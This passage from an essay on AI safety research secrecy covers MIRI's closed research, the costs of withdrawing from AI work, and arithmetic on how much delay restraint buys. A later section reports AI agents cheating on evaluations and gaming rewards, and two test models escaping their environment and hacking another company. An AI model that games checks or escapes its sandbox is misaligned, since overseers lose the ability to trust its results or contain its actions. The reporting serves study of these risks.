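Thomas Kwa gave a much closer view of such work in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022 and stayed for a year, working full-time until March and quarter-time after that. He belonged to a small team that began by asking why an AI system's abilities might outgrow its alignment, and ended up studying how an ideal goal-seeking mind would think. Its members had little research experience. Soares advised them one week in six, for about four hours a day.

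Soares kept most of his detailed ideas to himself because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more capable. By Kwa's account, Soares reasoned that a good team could manage without them, and that this team's chance of success was too small to justify the risk of sharing more. The team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but understood that they needed his approval to share his. They were there to learn to think as he did, so they often couldn't tell whose idea something was. Before talking to an outsider, they would have had to work out which ideas had led to which, and this discouraged them from sharing anything.

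They feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread from them to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. Kwa came to believe that they had too little evidence for this and had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). Late in the project they talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

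A reader asked what evidence anyone had for such a fear, and Kwa offered some rough numbers. He put the chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for capabilities at 15 per cent, though earlier in the project he would have said 45. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15 per cent chance of spreading from a careful team and a 50 per cent chance of spreading from one that talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives the chance of harm:

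| Chance that the ideas are useful for capabilities | Careful team | Team that talks widely |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Kwa's later view) | 2% | 8% |
| 45% (his earlier view) | 7% | 23% |

So on his later view, talking widely would have added about 5 percentage points to the risk, and on his earlier view about 16. Kwa warned that people can hardly tell a 10 per cent chance of such events from a 1 per cent chance. Still, the numbers explain why the team stayed quiet. If a group of beginners has a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough, even a 5-point risk of helping OpenAI may not seem worth taking.

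But this calculation includes only the benefit of succeeding. Criticism would have been useful even if the project was hopeless, because it would have freed several people to do something else. The team could also have shown its work in confidence to one careful critic, which is much less risky than sharing it widely.

Kwa thought the rules should have loosened as the project went on. Being stuck suggested that the team's ideas weren't very dangerous, and it made advice more valuable. He didn't expect a breakthrough to come all at once, so the team could have worked in the open until its results became impressive and then worked in private. That approach would have suited his project, but it would miss some dangerous findings. The induction heads paper, for instance, only explained existing models, but other people used it to design new ones.

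His teammates were less critical. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the secrecy rules "basically reasonable" and had learned more in a few months than at any other time, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett, whose opinion was somewhere between theirs, thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, and that better communication could have prevented this.

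Soares replied that he had not set out to mentor anyone, but that Vivek Hebbar, whose talent had attracted Kwa to the project, had asked him to. Soares had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his attention. He later added that the team's promises of privacy were to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement, not to him, and that perhaps not everyone had understood this. Kwa then clarified that Soares had demanded secrecy only in a couple of cases. The team may therefore have been stricter than Soares required because its members weren't sure what the rules were.

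### Secrets between colleagues

Kwa's team could at least talk freely among themselves. Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes a time when some of MIRI's researchers kept secrets from each other. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote that in her last year there many colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She remembered a rule against even asking colleagues what they were working on, because the question might force someone to admit to having a secret project. Researchers were supposed to go instead to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects.

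People also discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post estimating when powerful AI would arrive, arguing that a real conversation about dates among people like them would make it arrive sooner. She thought this atmosphere had contributed to her fear of doing enormous harm through small acts, though some readers blamed other influences for her distress.

The rule Taylor described would have worked against one of the benefits Soares later claimed for closed research, that colleagues could tell each other new ideas immediately. Her account shows how easily secrecy towards outsiders can become secrecy among colleagues, but not how MIRI's policy worked in practice, because she left the year before MIRI announced it.

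Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misconstrued some conversations. He later commented in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a LessWrong discussion of her second post on the subject, that many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He remembered that various researchers had wanted to do closed work and kept debating whether to hide only their results or also their topics and the names of the people involved. He had told them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they could get back to their research. Taylor remembered hearing the rule at a meeting and objecting to it, and she thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

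Several readers thought such a rule was normal. Armies and intelligence agencies tell people only what they need to know, because even trustworthy people make mistakes, and don't let some staff admit that a project exists. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule hid only who was working on something secret, and that nobody could learn to build AI from that. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without describing it, as Conjecture later did.

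Her suggestion seems better than the rule, although in a small institute a list of names might reveal a lot to someone who knew each person's speciality. Researchers also depend more than soldiers do on chance conversations. An executive can introduce two people with related ideas only after noticing the connection, and the researchers themselves are more likely to notice it.

### Would openness have done better?

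None of this shows that MIRI's research failed because it was closed. A small staff was trying to replace the foundations of machine learning, and most attempts that ambitious fail whether or not the work is public. Kwa blamed much of his team's trouble on its inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. He wasn't sure that full access to Soares's ideas would have made the project more successful, though he thought it more likely than not.

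MIRI does provide a rough comparison, because some of its researchers published their work during the same years. In 2020 Hubinger published a survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Scott Garrabrant published a new way of modelling agents, and Kosoy and Alex Appel published a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. The employee who saw almost no result from the 2020–21 push described MIRI's earlier work on the theory of agents as a great success, and MIRI had published much of that work.

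This comparison strongly favours open research, as it was bound to, because outsiders can count only the successes they can see. MIRI also chose what to release, and it warned that its public work was not representative of all its research. The researchers who worked in public may have had easier problems.

MIRI had to choose its secrecy rules before it knew whether the project would succeed. If it had found a better foundation for AI, engineers might have used it to build stronger systems, so the secrecy wasn't necessarily a mistake just because the project came to nothing. But Kwa's complaint was roughly that his team stayed just as secretive after learning that its work posed little risk.

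### The cost of staying out of AI

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, posted on LessWrong in October 2023, extended such complaints to the whole field. The rest of its sarcastic title is "But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines". The writer distinguished a slowdown that a government imposes on everyone, or that companies agree among themselves, from "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI keep themselves or their work out of it. The writer thought nearly all individual withdrawal did more harm than good, and described three kinds:

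- People leave capabilities research or refuse to enter it.
- Alignment researchers keep their results private or avoid topics that might help capabilities.
- People avoid anything connected with AI, such as investing in start-ups or writing apps that use it.

The writer argued that the first kind reduces the influence of people worried about AI. Companies would keep building AI, but with fewer staff who cared about the danger and fewer new alignment researchers. Governments would also hear less concern from leading AI scientists. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk listed prominent AI researchers first among its signatories, and the writer pointed out that it had not led with Yudkowsky.

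One reader answered that the public trusts professors such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio partly because they don't work for leading AI companies. The writer replied that both had earned their reputations by publishing AI research, which the norm now discourages, so fewer of the next generation of professors would be worried about AI. The reader thought this would take decades to have much effect, in which case the argument matters little to anyone who expects powerful AI soon.

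Christiano called for a pause in 2026 while he sat on OpenAI's board, which is some evidence that people worried about AI can be useful inside a company. But he made his name in alignment research, so his example doesn't show that such people need to work on capabilities.

The writer also expected withdrawal to make alignment research worse. Researchers outside the companies have less computing power and less access to the newest models. Researchers who avoid risky topics may also avoid the best ones, because learning how to build an aligned general intelligence requires learning something about how to build a general intelligence. Soares treated the same overlap as a reason for more secrecy.

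The remaining complaint was that caution isolates safety researchers. The people who build the most advanced AI can't adopt a safety method if nobody shows it to them. One reader doubted that a few people in Berkeley or London, talking to no one else, could solve alignment, and was certain that they couldn't get every leading company to use the solution.

Another reader thought MIRI no longer led the discussion of AI safety and partly blamed its lack of significant publications since the mid-2010s. That gap began before the 2018 policy, so the policy can't fully explain it. Safety research has drifted away from universities for other reasons as well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes much of it moving to AI companies, and to non-profits that have more resources than universities and can work faster.

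The writer called the benefit of this withdrawal a minor slowdown but didn't estimate its size. The essay is therefore a useful list of drawbacks, but it can't show that they outweigh the benefit.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, found the essay's mockery annoying but agreed that the costs were real. He objected to judging them all together. He thought that someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety, for example, should ask after a while what they are actually working on, whether they have argued for safety at all, and whether colleagues are changing their values in ways they wouldn't endorse. An investor should ask what would have happened to the company without the investment, and whether it listens to its investors.

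The writer answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and thought only about reducing the danger. The writer argued that frightened people dismiss uncertain benefits while taking equally uncertain harms seriously. This may well be true, but Byrnes thought it was a bad reason to ignore the harms. Some decisions speed up AI a great deal for very little benefit, and people who have resolved not to think about timelines won't notice when they are making one.

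Byrnes also described ideas that a researcher can keep quiet about without losing much. An example is an idea that would be important if true and that anyone who builds AGI will have to discover. The researcher can keep thinking about it in private, wait until somebody else publishes it, and then talk freely about the safety work that depends on it.

Withholding an idea works only if the safety work that depends on it can wait. Suppose companies will discover the idea in 2030 and build AGI with it in 2033. If other researchers need two years to turn the idea into a safety method, they can start in 2030 and finish in time. If they need five, someone has to tell them by 2028. The researcher therefore has to guess both how soon others will find the idea and how long the safety work will take. Byrnes said he found such decisions stressful and would never know whether he had made the right ones,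 but he preferred deciding case by case to a blanket policy.

### Newcomers who stop before they start

Such decisions are even harder for a newcomer who can't yet tell an important result from a trivial one. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* mentions young scientists who decide against a doctorate in AI because they would have to publish a paper. Nobody knows how many there are, because the field has no record of people who never entered it.

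Other people's secrecy can also discourage newcomers. The writer who complained about MIRI's unexplained failures was trying to enter the field, and thought people were afraid to suggest strange ideas partly because MIRI might already have tried them in secret. The writer urged newcomers to publish rough ideas anyway, and wanted experienced groups to pay more beginners while they learned.

One reader of the 2023 essay suspected that people early in their careers need to worry less about accidentally helping capabilities, because the worry may paralyse them, and that they should take more care as they advance. This is sensible advice about a student's first papers, which are unlikely to speed up AI. It is less sensible about a first job, because even a junior engineer at a leading AI company may work directly on its next model.

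The essay quotes more specific advice that Mowshowitz had given as an example of excessive caution. He thought the worst things to do were working directly on AI capabilities and funding that work. Building applications seemed less bad to him, though successful ones attract money for more capabilities research. He also disliked spreading excitement about AI, but thought few people could do much harm that way without a large audience. This could reassure a nervous student, since it implies that most of what a student does with AI hardly matters.

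Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggested that people drawn to interpretability first look for a safety topic with no application to capabilities, and then for a safer part of interpretability. They advised anyone who still chose a riskier part to learn how such research can help capabilities and to think carefully about whom to tell. A newcomer who follows this advice can still do some research.

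Another reader joked that people who set no limit on their caution would have to quit their jobs and live off the land as hermits, because the whole economy is connected to AI. Since the land might be connected to the economy too, they would then have to learn to survive on sunlight alone.

### Signs that caution has become too expensive

A group can't measure what it would have achieved in the open, but it should reconsider its rules if it notices any of these:

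- Researchers don't know what they are allowed to share, so they share nothing.
- A project has run for six months without criticism from anyone outside it.
- The work is stuck, but the rules are as strict as they were when everyone hoped for a breakthrough.
- Colleagues can't ask what the others are working on, and nobody can say what harm the answer would do.
- A project has failed, and its members can't tell other safety researchers why.
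- A newcomer drops a topic without being able to say who might use the results to speed up AI, or how.

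## Estimating how much time restraint buys and what it is worth

To decide whether any time gained by caution justifies the drawbacks, a group needs to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive if it published, and how much that would matter. Nobody can measure either quantity, but people have argued about both in enough detail for others to check their arithmetic, and events since 2023 have tested some of their predictions.

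### How long a secret keeps others waiting

Withholding a method gains time only until someone else finds it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued that others often find a method quickly. His example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. By his account, several people came up with it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model.

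*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from Conjecture, uses the same example to argue the opposite. For a few years, hardly anyone knew the trick except a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's models. Once it became widely known, companies trained their models to reason this way, and the models became much more capable. The post argues that the delay before the trick became widely known had slowed progress drastically.

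People discovered the trick quickly but adopted it slowly, and the dispute is about why adoption was slow. Christiano blamed limited access to GPT-3 and the fact that the trick didn't yet work very well. If he is right, an early paper would not have helped companies much, because they also needed better models. If adoption was slow only because few people knew about the trick, a famous paper might have saved companies a year or more. Nobody in the debate estimated how much the delay had mattered.

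A group can roughly estimate how long it would delay others by withholding a finding. Suppose 12 other teams work on similar problems, and each would take two years on average to find the same method. If each team is as likely to succeed in one month as in any other, the first will succeed after about two months on average. The delay will be longer if that team also keeps quiet, or if nobody takes the method seriously at first.

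### How small the safety groups are

Most progress in AI comes from people who aren't trying to make it safe. Hobbhahn and Räuker's 2021 count found that about one AI paper in a hundred concerned safety, and the imbalance persists. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes a July 2026 count, based on LinkedIn, of roughly 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A non-profit with 30 researchers is about 0.1% of that size. Many of the 26,000 do no research, so the comparison somewhat understates the non-profit's share of researchers, but the companies also have far more computing power.

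AI companies also have far more money than they did in 2023, when Christiano described them as investing billions of dollars in larger language models. In 2025 and 2026 the largest technology companies spent hundreds of billions a year on chips, data centres and other equipment. If a forecast persuaded an investor to put an extra $1 billion into AI in a year when companies spent $400 billion, spending would rise by 0.25%. Even if progress sped up in proportion, companies would finish that year's work only about 22 hours early. They would probably gain less, because chips and trained researchers are scarce and extra money can't immediately increase the supply.

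The same billion would have mattered far more in 2015, when it was the whole sum that Musk wanted OpenAI to announce. A warning that influences the founder of a new company, or the rare paper that changes how everyone builds AI, can matter much more than these averages suggest. Still, some effects must be smaller than people fear. Christiano noticed that people blamed so many things for speeding up AI, from news coverage to training new researchers, that together they would explain far more than all the variation in its pace.

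### Whether a small push grows

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even small speed-ups are dangerous because they compound. In its hypothetical example, a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows by 20 per cent a year to about $12 billion after ten years.

A critic who commented on the post replied that steady exponential growth doesn't work like this. Suppose capabilities grow at a rate *k* and a release multiplies them by 1 + *a*. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

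ln(1 + *a*) / *k*

If capabilities double every year, *k* is about 0.69, and a 5 per cent boost brings every milestone forward by 26 days. The gap in capabilities widens over time, but the milestones still arrive only 26 days early, whether the boost comes ten years before dangerous AI or one. The $2 billion grows sixfold, but so does everybody else's money if it grows at the same rate. A group can therefore ignore compounding and estimate how long the rest of the field would take to make the same progress. The critic also pointed out that the "small" increase in the post's graph brought catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the time remaining.

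The worry is more serious if AI progress speeds itself up. Another commenter suggested that early improvements might matter more in a hyperbolic model, in which the growth rate rises with capabilities. In the simplest such model, a 5 per cent boost always removes about 4.8 per cent of the remaining time, which is 174 days if ten years remain but only 17 if one year remains. Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research makes this model more plausible than it was in 2023, though nobody has shown that it fits.

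### A guess of ten per cent

A norm that many people follow could have more effect than a decision about one paper. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant guessed that publication norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 per cent. This person mentioned the writer Gwern, whom many researchers had named as an influence even though Gwern didn't seem to be trying to advance capabilities. An opponent doubted that Gwern accounted for even 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities. The first participant replied that almost no individual accounts for that much, but that norms affect many people at once.

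A 10 per cent slower pace would delay powerful AI by about 13 months if it is ten years away at today's speed, and by four months if it is three years away. But 10 per cent seems high for a norm that only safety researchers follow. If they do about one per cent of AI research, even their total silence would slow progress by 10 per cent only if they were ten times as influential as the average researcher. That is believable for a few people at leading companies, but much less so for people at most non-profits.

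The opponent agreed that publication norms could substantially affect capabilities, but thought the norms would also slow interpretability and do more harm than good. The two discussed odds on whether skilled engineers would put any of Olah's interpretability work among the ten best things to read. A survey could have settled the question with better evidence than either person's impression.

### What a year of delay is worth

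The participant who guessed 10 per cent thought such a change might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how dangerous AI is. Bostrom's view implies that a reduction of that size justifies a delay only if it outweighs the other risks humanity faces during the delay.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, estimated how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumed that causes other than AI carry a 0.1 per cent annual chance of existential catastrophe. If safe superintelligence would end both, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should want each year of delay to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, and someone who cares only about people alive today, by at least 0.75. Carlsmith thought the first few years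 of a well-run delay would easily achieve this. If powerful AI is ten years away, the commenter's guess ranges from roughly break-even to clearly worthwhile by Carlsmith's standard for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

Delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk quickly enough, however high the risk is to begin with. If AI has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone now and the same chance a year later, waiting that year gains nothing. Extra time can also be worth less than better tools. In a discussion of interpretability research, a writer called 1a3orn said they would rather have AI six months sooner, with tools that let everyone easily look inside their models, than six months later without them.

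### Christiano's argument from overhang

Christiano thought the value of a day's delay depends heavily on when it comes. He gave his reasoning in July 2023 to explain why he wanted ARC Evals to share more about language-model agents. If companies were spending billions on larger models but only millions on turning them into agents, there would be an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody had made yet, and a little more money could later produce a sudden leap. Making those improvements now leaves fewer for later, which slows progress at that point.

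The clawback is the share of a speed-up in AI that slower progress later cancels out. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

He also thought that a day when AI is very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and perhaps much more. By then many more people would be working on the risks, they could study failures in systems much like the ones they feared, and governments would pay more attention. For policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of an extra day to double several more times.

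Let *c* be the clawback and *w* the value of a later day, measured in present days. A one-day speed-up loses one day now and returns *c* days worth *w* each, so its net effect is *cw* − 1. The table gives the result in present days:

| Clawback (*c*) | Later day worth the same (*w* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*w* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*w* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
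| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Powerful AI arrives sooner in all of these cases. With a clawback of 0.9, for example, it still arrives a tenth of a day sooner. The result can be positive only because more of the remaining time falls in the period when AI is powerful enough for people to study its dangers and take them seriously.

Christiano's two best guesses give a net effect of exactly zero, so a small disagreement with either can change whether a speed-up does good or harm. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment insights must come one after another may value an early day as highly as a late one, which makes *w* 1. A speed-up then does harm unless later slowness recovers the whole day. Someone who expects governments to do nothing until AI frightens them might set *w* at 4, in which case a speed-up does good overall if the clawback is above 0.25.

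Christiano didn't count the help future AI will give safety researchers. He thought this help makes later time more valuable but also harder to win back, and that the effects cancel out.

### Why clawback averages zero

This argument can't justify speeding up everything. Suppose all kinds of progress, from chips and software to the training of new scientists, jumped ahead by one day. The world would be where it would otherwise have been tomorrow, so every later step would also come one day early and there would be no clawback. Christiano concluded that clawback must average zero over all kinds of progress. If a one-day advance in agents brings powerful AI forward by only half a day, a one-day advance in some other kind of progress must bring it forward by more than a day.

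He thought software improvements and AI-specific investment probably had a positive clawback, while the clawback for progress in the quantity and quality of computing power was well below zero. An area that gets little money can expand easily later, so early work there replaces work that would have happened anyway. Chip-making already gets a lot of money and is hard to expand, so an advance there relieves a shortage that would have held everyone back. If the clawback for chip-making is −0.5 and *w* is 2, a one-day advance does as much harm as losing two present days.

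If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train bigger models next year. To scale up again, they must wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make more chips, and after that for new factories. A group that fears speeding up AI should therefore consider what kind of progress its release would cause. If the release only leads companies to buy existing chips earlier, slower progress later may make up for some of the lost time. If it leads a government to build chip factories, more time may be lost than it seems.

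One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* thought that closing an overhang is clearly good only if someone is almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early has no lasting effect. Lasting effects would include investors spending more, or researchers having more time to get new ideas from the improved systems. Building better agents can hardly meet the second condition, because impressive agents attract investors.

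Christiano accepted that better agents would bring in investment. He tentatively thought that speeding up their development was probably good, but he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to improve safety. He was less sure about speeding up AI in general. He thought the world would have been safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because they would have used up many easy gains long ago. By 2023 he expected a general speed-up to do harm on average, though less than many people feared.

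### The value of knowing what AI can do

Christiano was much more confident that groups should share information about capabilities. Developers who underestimate their models won't protect them properly, and may wrongly assume, for instance, that a model can't tell a test from real use. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that sharing such information did 5 to 10 times more good than harm.

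He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. He thought, as METR's defenders later did, that a report mainly informs outsiders. In his view, the keenest developers were already moving as fast as they could, and each additional enthusiast would speed up progress less than the last. He thought clear evidence would have more effect on government and company policy.

The guess also depends partly on clawback. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and *w* is 2, so that each day of speed-up does as much harm as losing 0.2 of a present day. If there is in fact no clawback, the harm is a whole day, which is five times as much, and a benefit that seemed 5 to 10 times as large as the harm is only 1 to 2 times as large. Christiano didn't say what clawback he had assumed, but the example shows that sharing could still be worthwhile, by a much smaller margin, if he was wrong about overhang.

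### How Christiano's predictions turned out

Part of Christiano's case for agents was that they seemed safe. He pictured agents working in small steps that a person could understand and would approve of. Such agents wouldn't need a measurable goal, so he thought they might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking (cheating to score well). One reader objected that companies would probably train agents directly on complicated tasks instead, and that those agents would be hard to check.

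The reader's forecast has been more accurate. By early 2025, when the best models could reliably do only a small part of a skilled person's work, OpenAI's researchers had caught the cheating model that *AI 2027* cites. Reviewers at NIST, the American standards agency, also looked through records of earlier tests and confirmed cases in which agents had cheated, including by finding information that the test's designers didn't mean them to have.

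In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. It counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task, and used another AI model to review each agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody had told the models to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the reviewing model may have missed some cheating.

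That July, two of OpenAI's test models escaped their test environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* calls this the most famous case of reward hacking.

In December Gray Swan, a security company, published a tracker of how often AI agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates over 25 scenarios:

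| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Very capable models, then, don't have to cheat often. But Gray Swan and AISI used different tests, so their results don't show that cheating fell between July and December. Gray Swan also warned that a low rate adds up, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If an agent has 50 chances a day and a 0.8 per cent probability of cheating on each, it has about a 33 per cent chance of cheating at least once that day. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is 88 per cent.

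Gray Swan explains that models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check and they find a way to pass it without doing the task. Christiano had hoped that agents wouldn't need this kind of training. There is more support for his hope that people could follow an agent's reasoning, since AISI relied on that reasoning to catch the models cheating. On balance, the evidence weakens his claim that agents are a safe kind of AI, which was one of his reasons for not minding faster progress on them. It doesn't affect the argument about overhang.

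There is no sign yet that early investment in AI has led to slower progress later. METR's measurements suggest that progress has sped up since 2024. This doesn't refute Christiano, because AI might have advanced even faster in 2026 if people had made fewer of the easy improvements earlier. But no one can observe that alternative, which makes clawback very hard to test.

### Whether governments responded to capabilities

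Christiano predicted that governments would react mainly to what AI could do, at least until it caused a major incident. Events in 2026 mostly support him. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials judged it similarly capable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed growing support for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in capabilities.

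This is also some evidence that later days are worth more, since officials did things in 2026 that few people would have expected in 2023. One person Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing AI was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. After seeing how much agents helped the best safety researchers, this person thought six extra months might decide the outcome.

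But the officials restricted the release of finished models, not the development of new ones. The reports also don't show that public information prompted the restrictions. Officials could have learned as much from private tests, in which case an evaluator could have briefed them without informing investors. The hacking incident may have done more than any measurement to change people's minds about a slowdown.

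### The case for a much higher bar

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that people who fear AI should deliberately advance it only when the case for doing so is overwhelming, and that a best estimate of a slightly positive effect is not enough. It compares speeding up AI to stealing, which most people accept is sometimes necessary but only with a much better reason than an ordinary act requires.

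They argued that people will too easily find reasons to advance capabilities, because investors and universities reward such work with money and prestige. They also worried that one group can act without anyone else's agreement. If ten groups each consider releasing the same harmful method, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them releases it. And nobody has a theory that predicts which improvements are safe to add to which models, so each advance risks a catastrophe that its makers can't foresee.

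A critic who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind and at an academic research centre didn't recognise these incentives. In the critic's experience, alignment researchers felt uncomfortable about contributing to a danger, and their friends respected them more for working on safety than on capabilities. The critic also thought it strange to reject an action because it has some bad effects, regardless of its good ones. Christiano made a related objection that no default is safe, since keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do might itself lead to catastrophe.

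He did agree that small groups shouldn't act against the consensus about a risk. He believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing information about capabilities, and said he would be more doubtful if he learned that most opposed it. Asking other groups before publishing addresses the ten-group problem better than just raising the bar for publication, because another group can point out a mistake before the work is published.

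A group can still turn the higher bar into a number, for example by publishing only if it expects the benefit to be at least three times the harm. Publishing capability information would pass on Christiano's guess, even if he had overestimated the benefit by half. Speeding up agents because of overhang would fail, since his figures put the gain and the loss about equal. A margin like this seems sensible for deliberate capabilities work, where commercial incentives could bias the estimate and nobody can undo a mistake. Demanding overwhelming proof before publishing an evaluation makes less sense, because withholding the evaluation can also do irreversible harm.

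### A slowdown that binds every developer

All these estimates concern groups that hold back while everyone else continues. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Willison later reported a total of 1,324.

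The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, but the letter didn't call for an immediate one. Some went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Soares thought the letter understated the danger because it opened with the prospect of a dramatically better future and never mentioned extinction. By the evening of 28 July, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter's aim.

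If a slowdown bound everyone, no competitor could do the work that others held back, and governments could choose when to gain the time. A group that withheld a method in 2023 gained time then, but a treaty could add time when AI is much more powerful and, if Christiano is right, each day is worth at least twice as much.

A slowdown could create an overhang. Suppose a treaty stops companies from training larger models for 12 months, but they keep buying chips and improving their methods. If they make up half the lost progress soon after the treaty ends, the world has gained only six months and then faces a sudden leap. Carlsmith worries about this, but he is more concerned that an international slowdown might concentrate power or benefit authoritarian governments. He wants any restraint to work in stages, with alignment research continuing throughout and developers moving to the next stage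 once they meet its safety standard.

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the position may be less hopeless than that. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a future it leads at 100 points, one its rival leads at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at zero. If the rival rushes and wins, the country can expect 20 points, so it would rather win the race itself and expect 50. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 points and waiting is worth 67.5. Each country does best by waiting, as long as it trusts the other to wait.

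On these figures, the countries mainly need a way to check on each other, because if each side assumes that the other will cheat, both will race even though both would prefer to wait. But a government that thinks AI is perfectly safe will rush anyway, so warnings about the danger would still matter.

Some people don't want to leave this to governments. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the letter, hoped the companies would start designing such mechanisms themselves. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the people who wrote three state AI safety laws called on companies to immediately set up an agreed system for pacing AI.

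Evaluators would have a clearer role in such a system. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, calls for developers to pause together when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought a company should pause if it found such capabilities. Test results would then help to trigger a pause, and investors who read them would have less power to speed up the next model.

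Whether a safety group should publish a technical finding would depend on what the agreement limited. If it capped model capability, the group could publish a method that also made training more efficient, because developers couldn't lawfully use the method to exceed the cap. If it capped only computing power, the same method would let developers build a stronger model within the limit, so the group would have more reason to keep it private than it has today.
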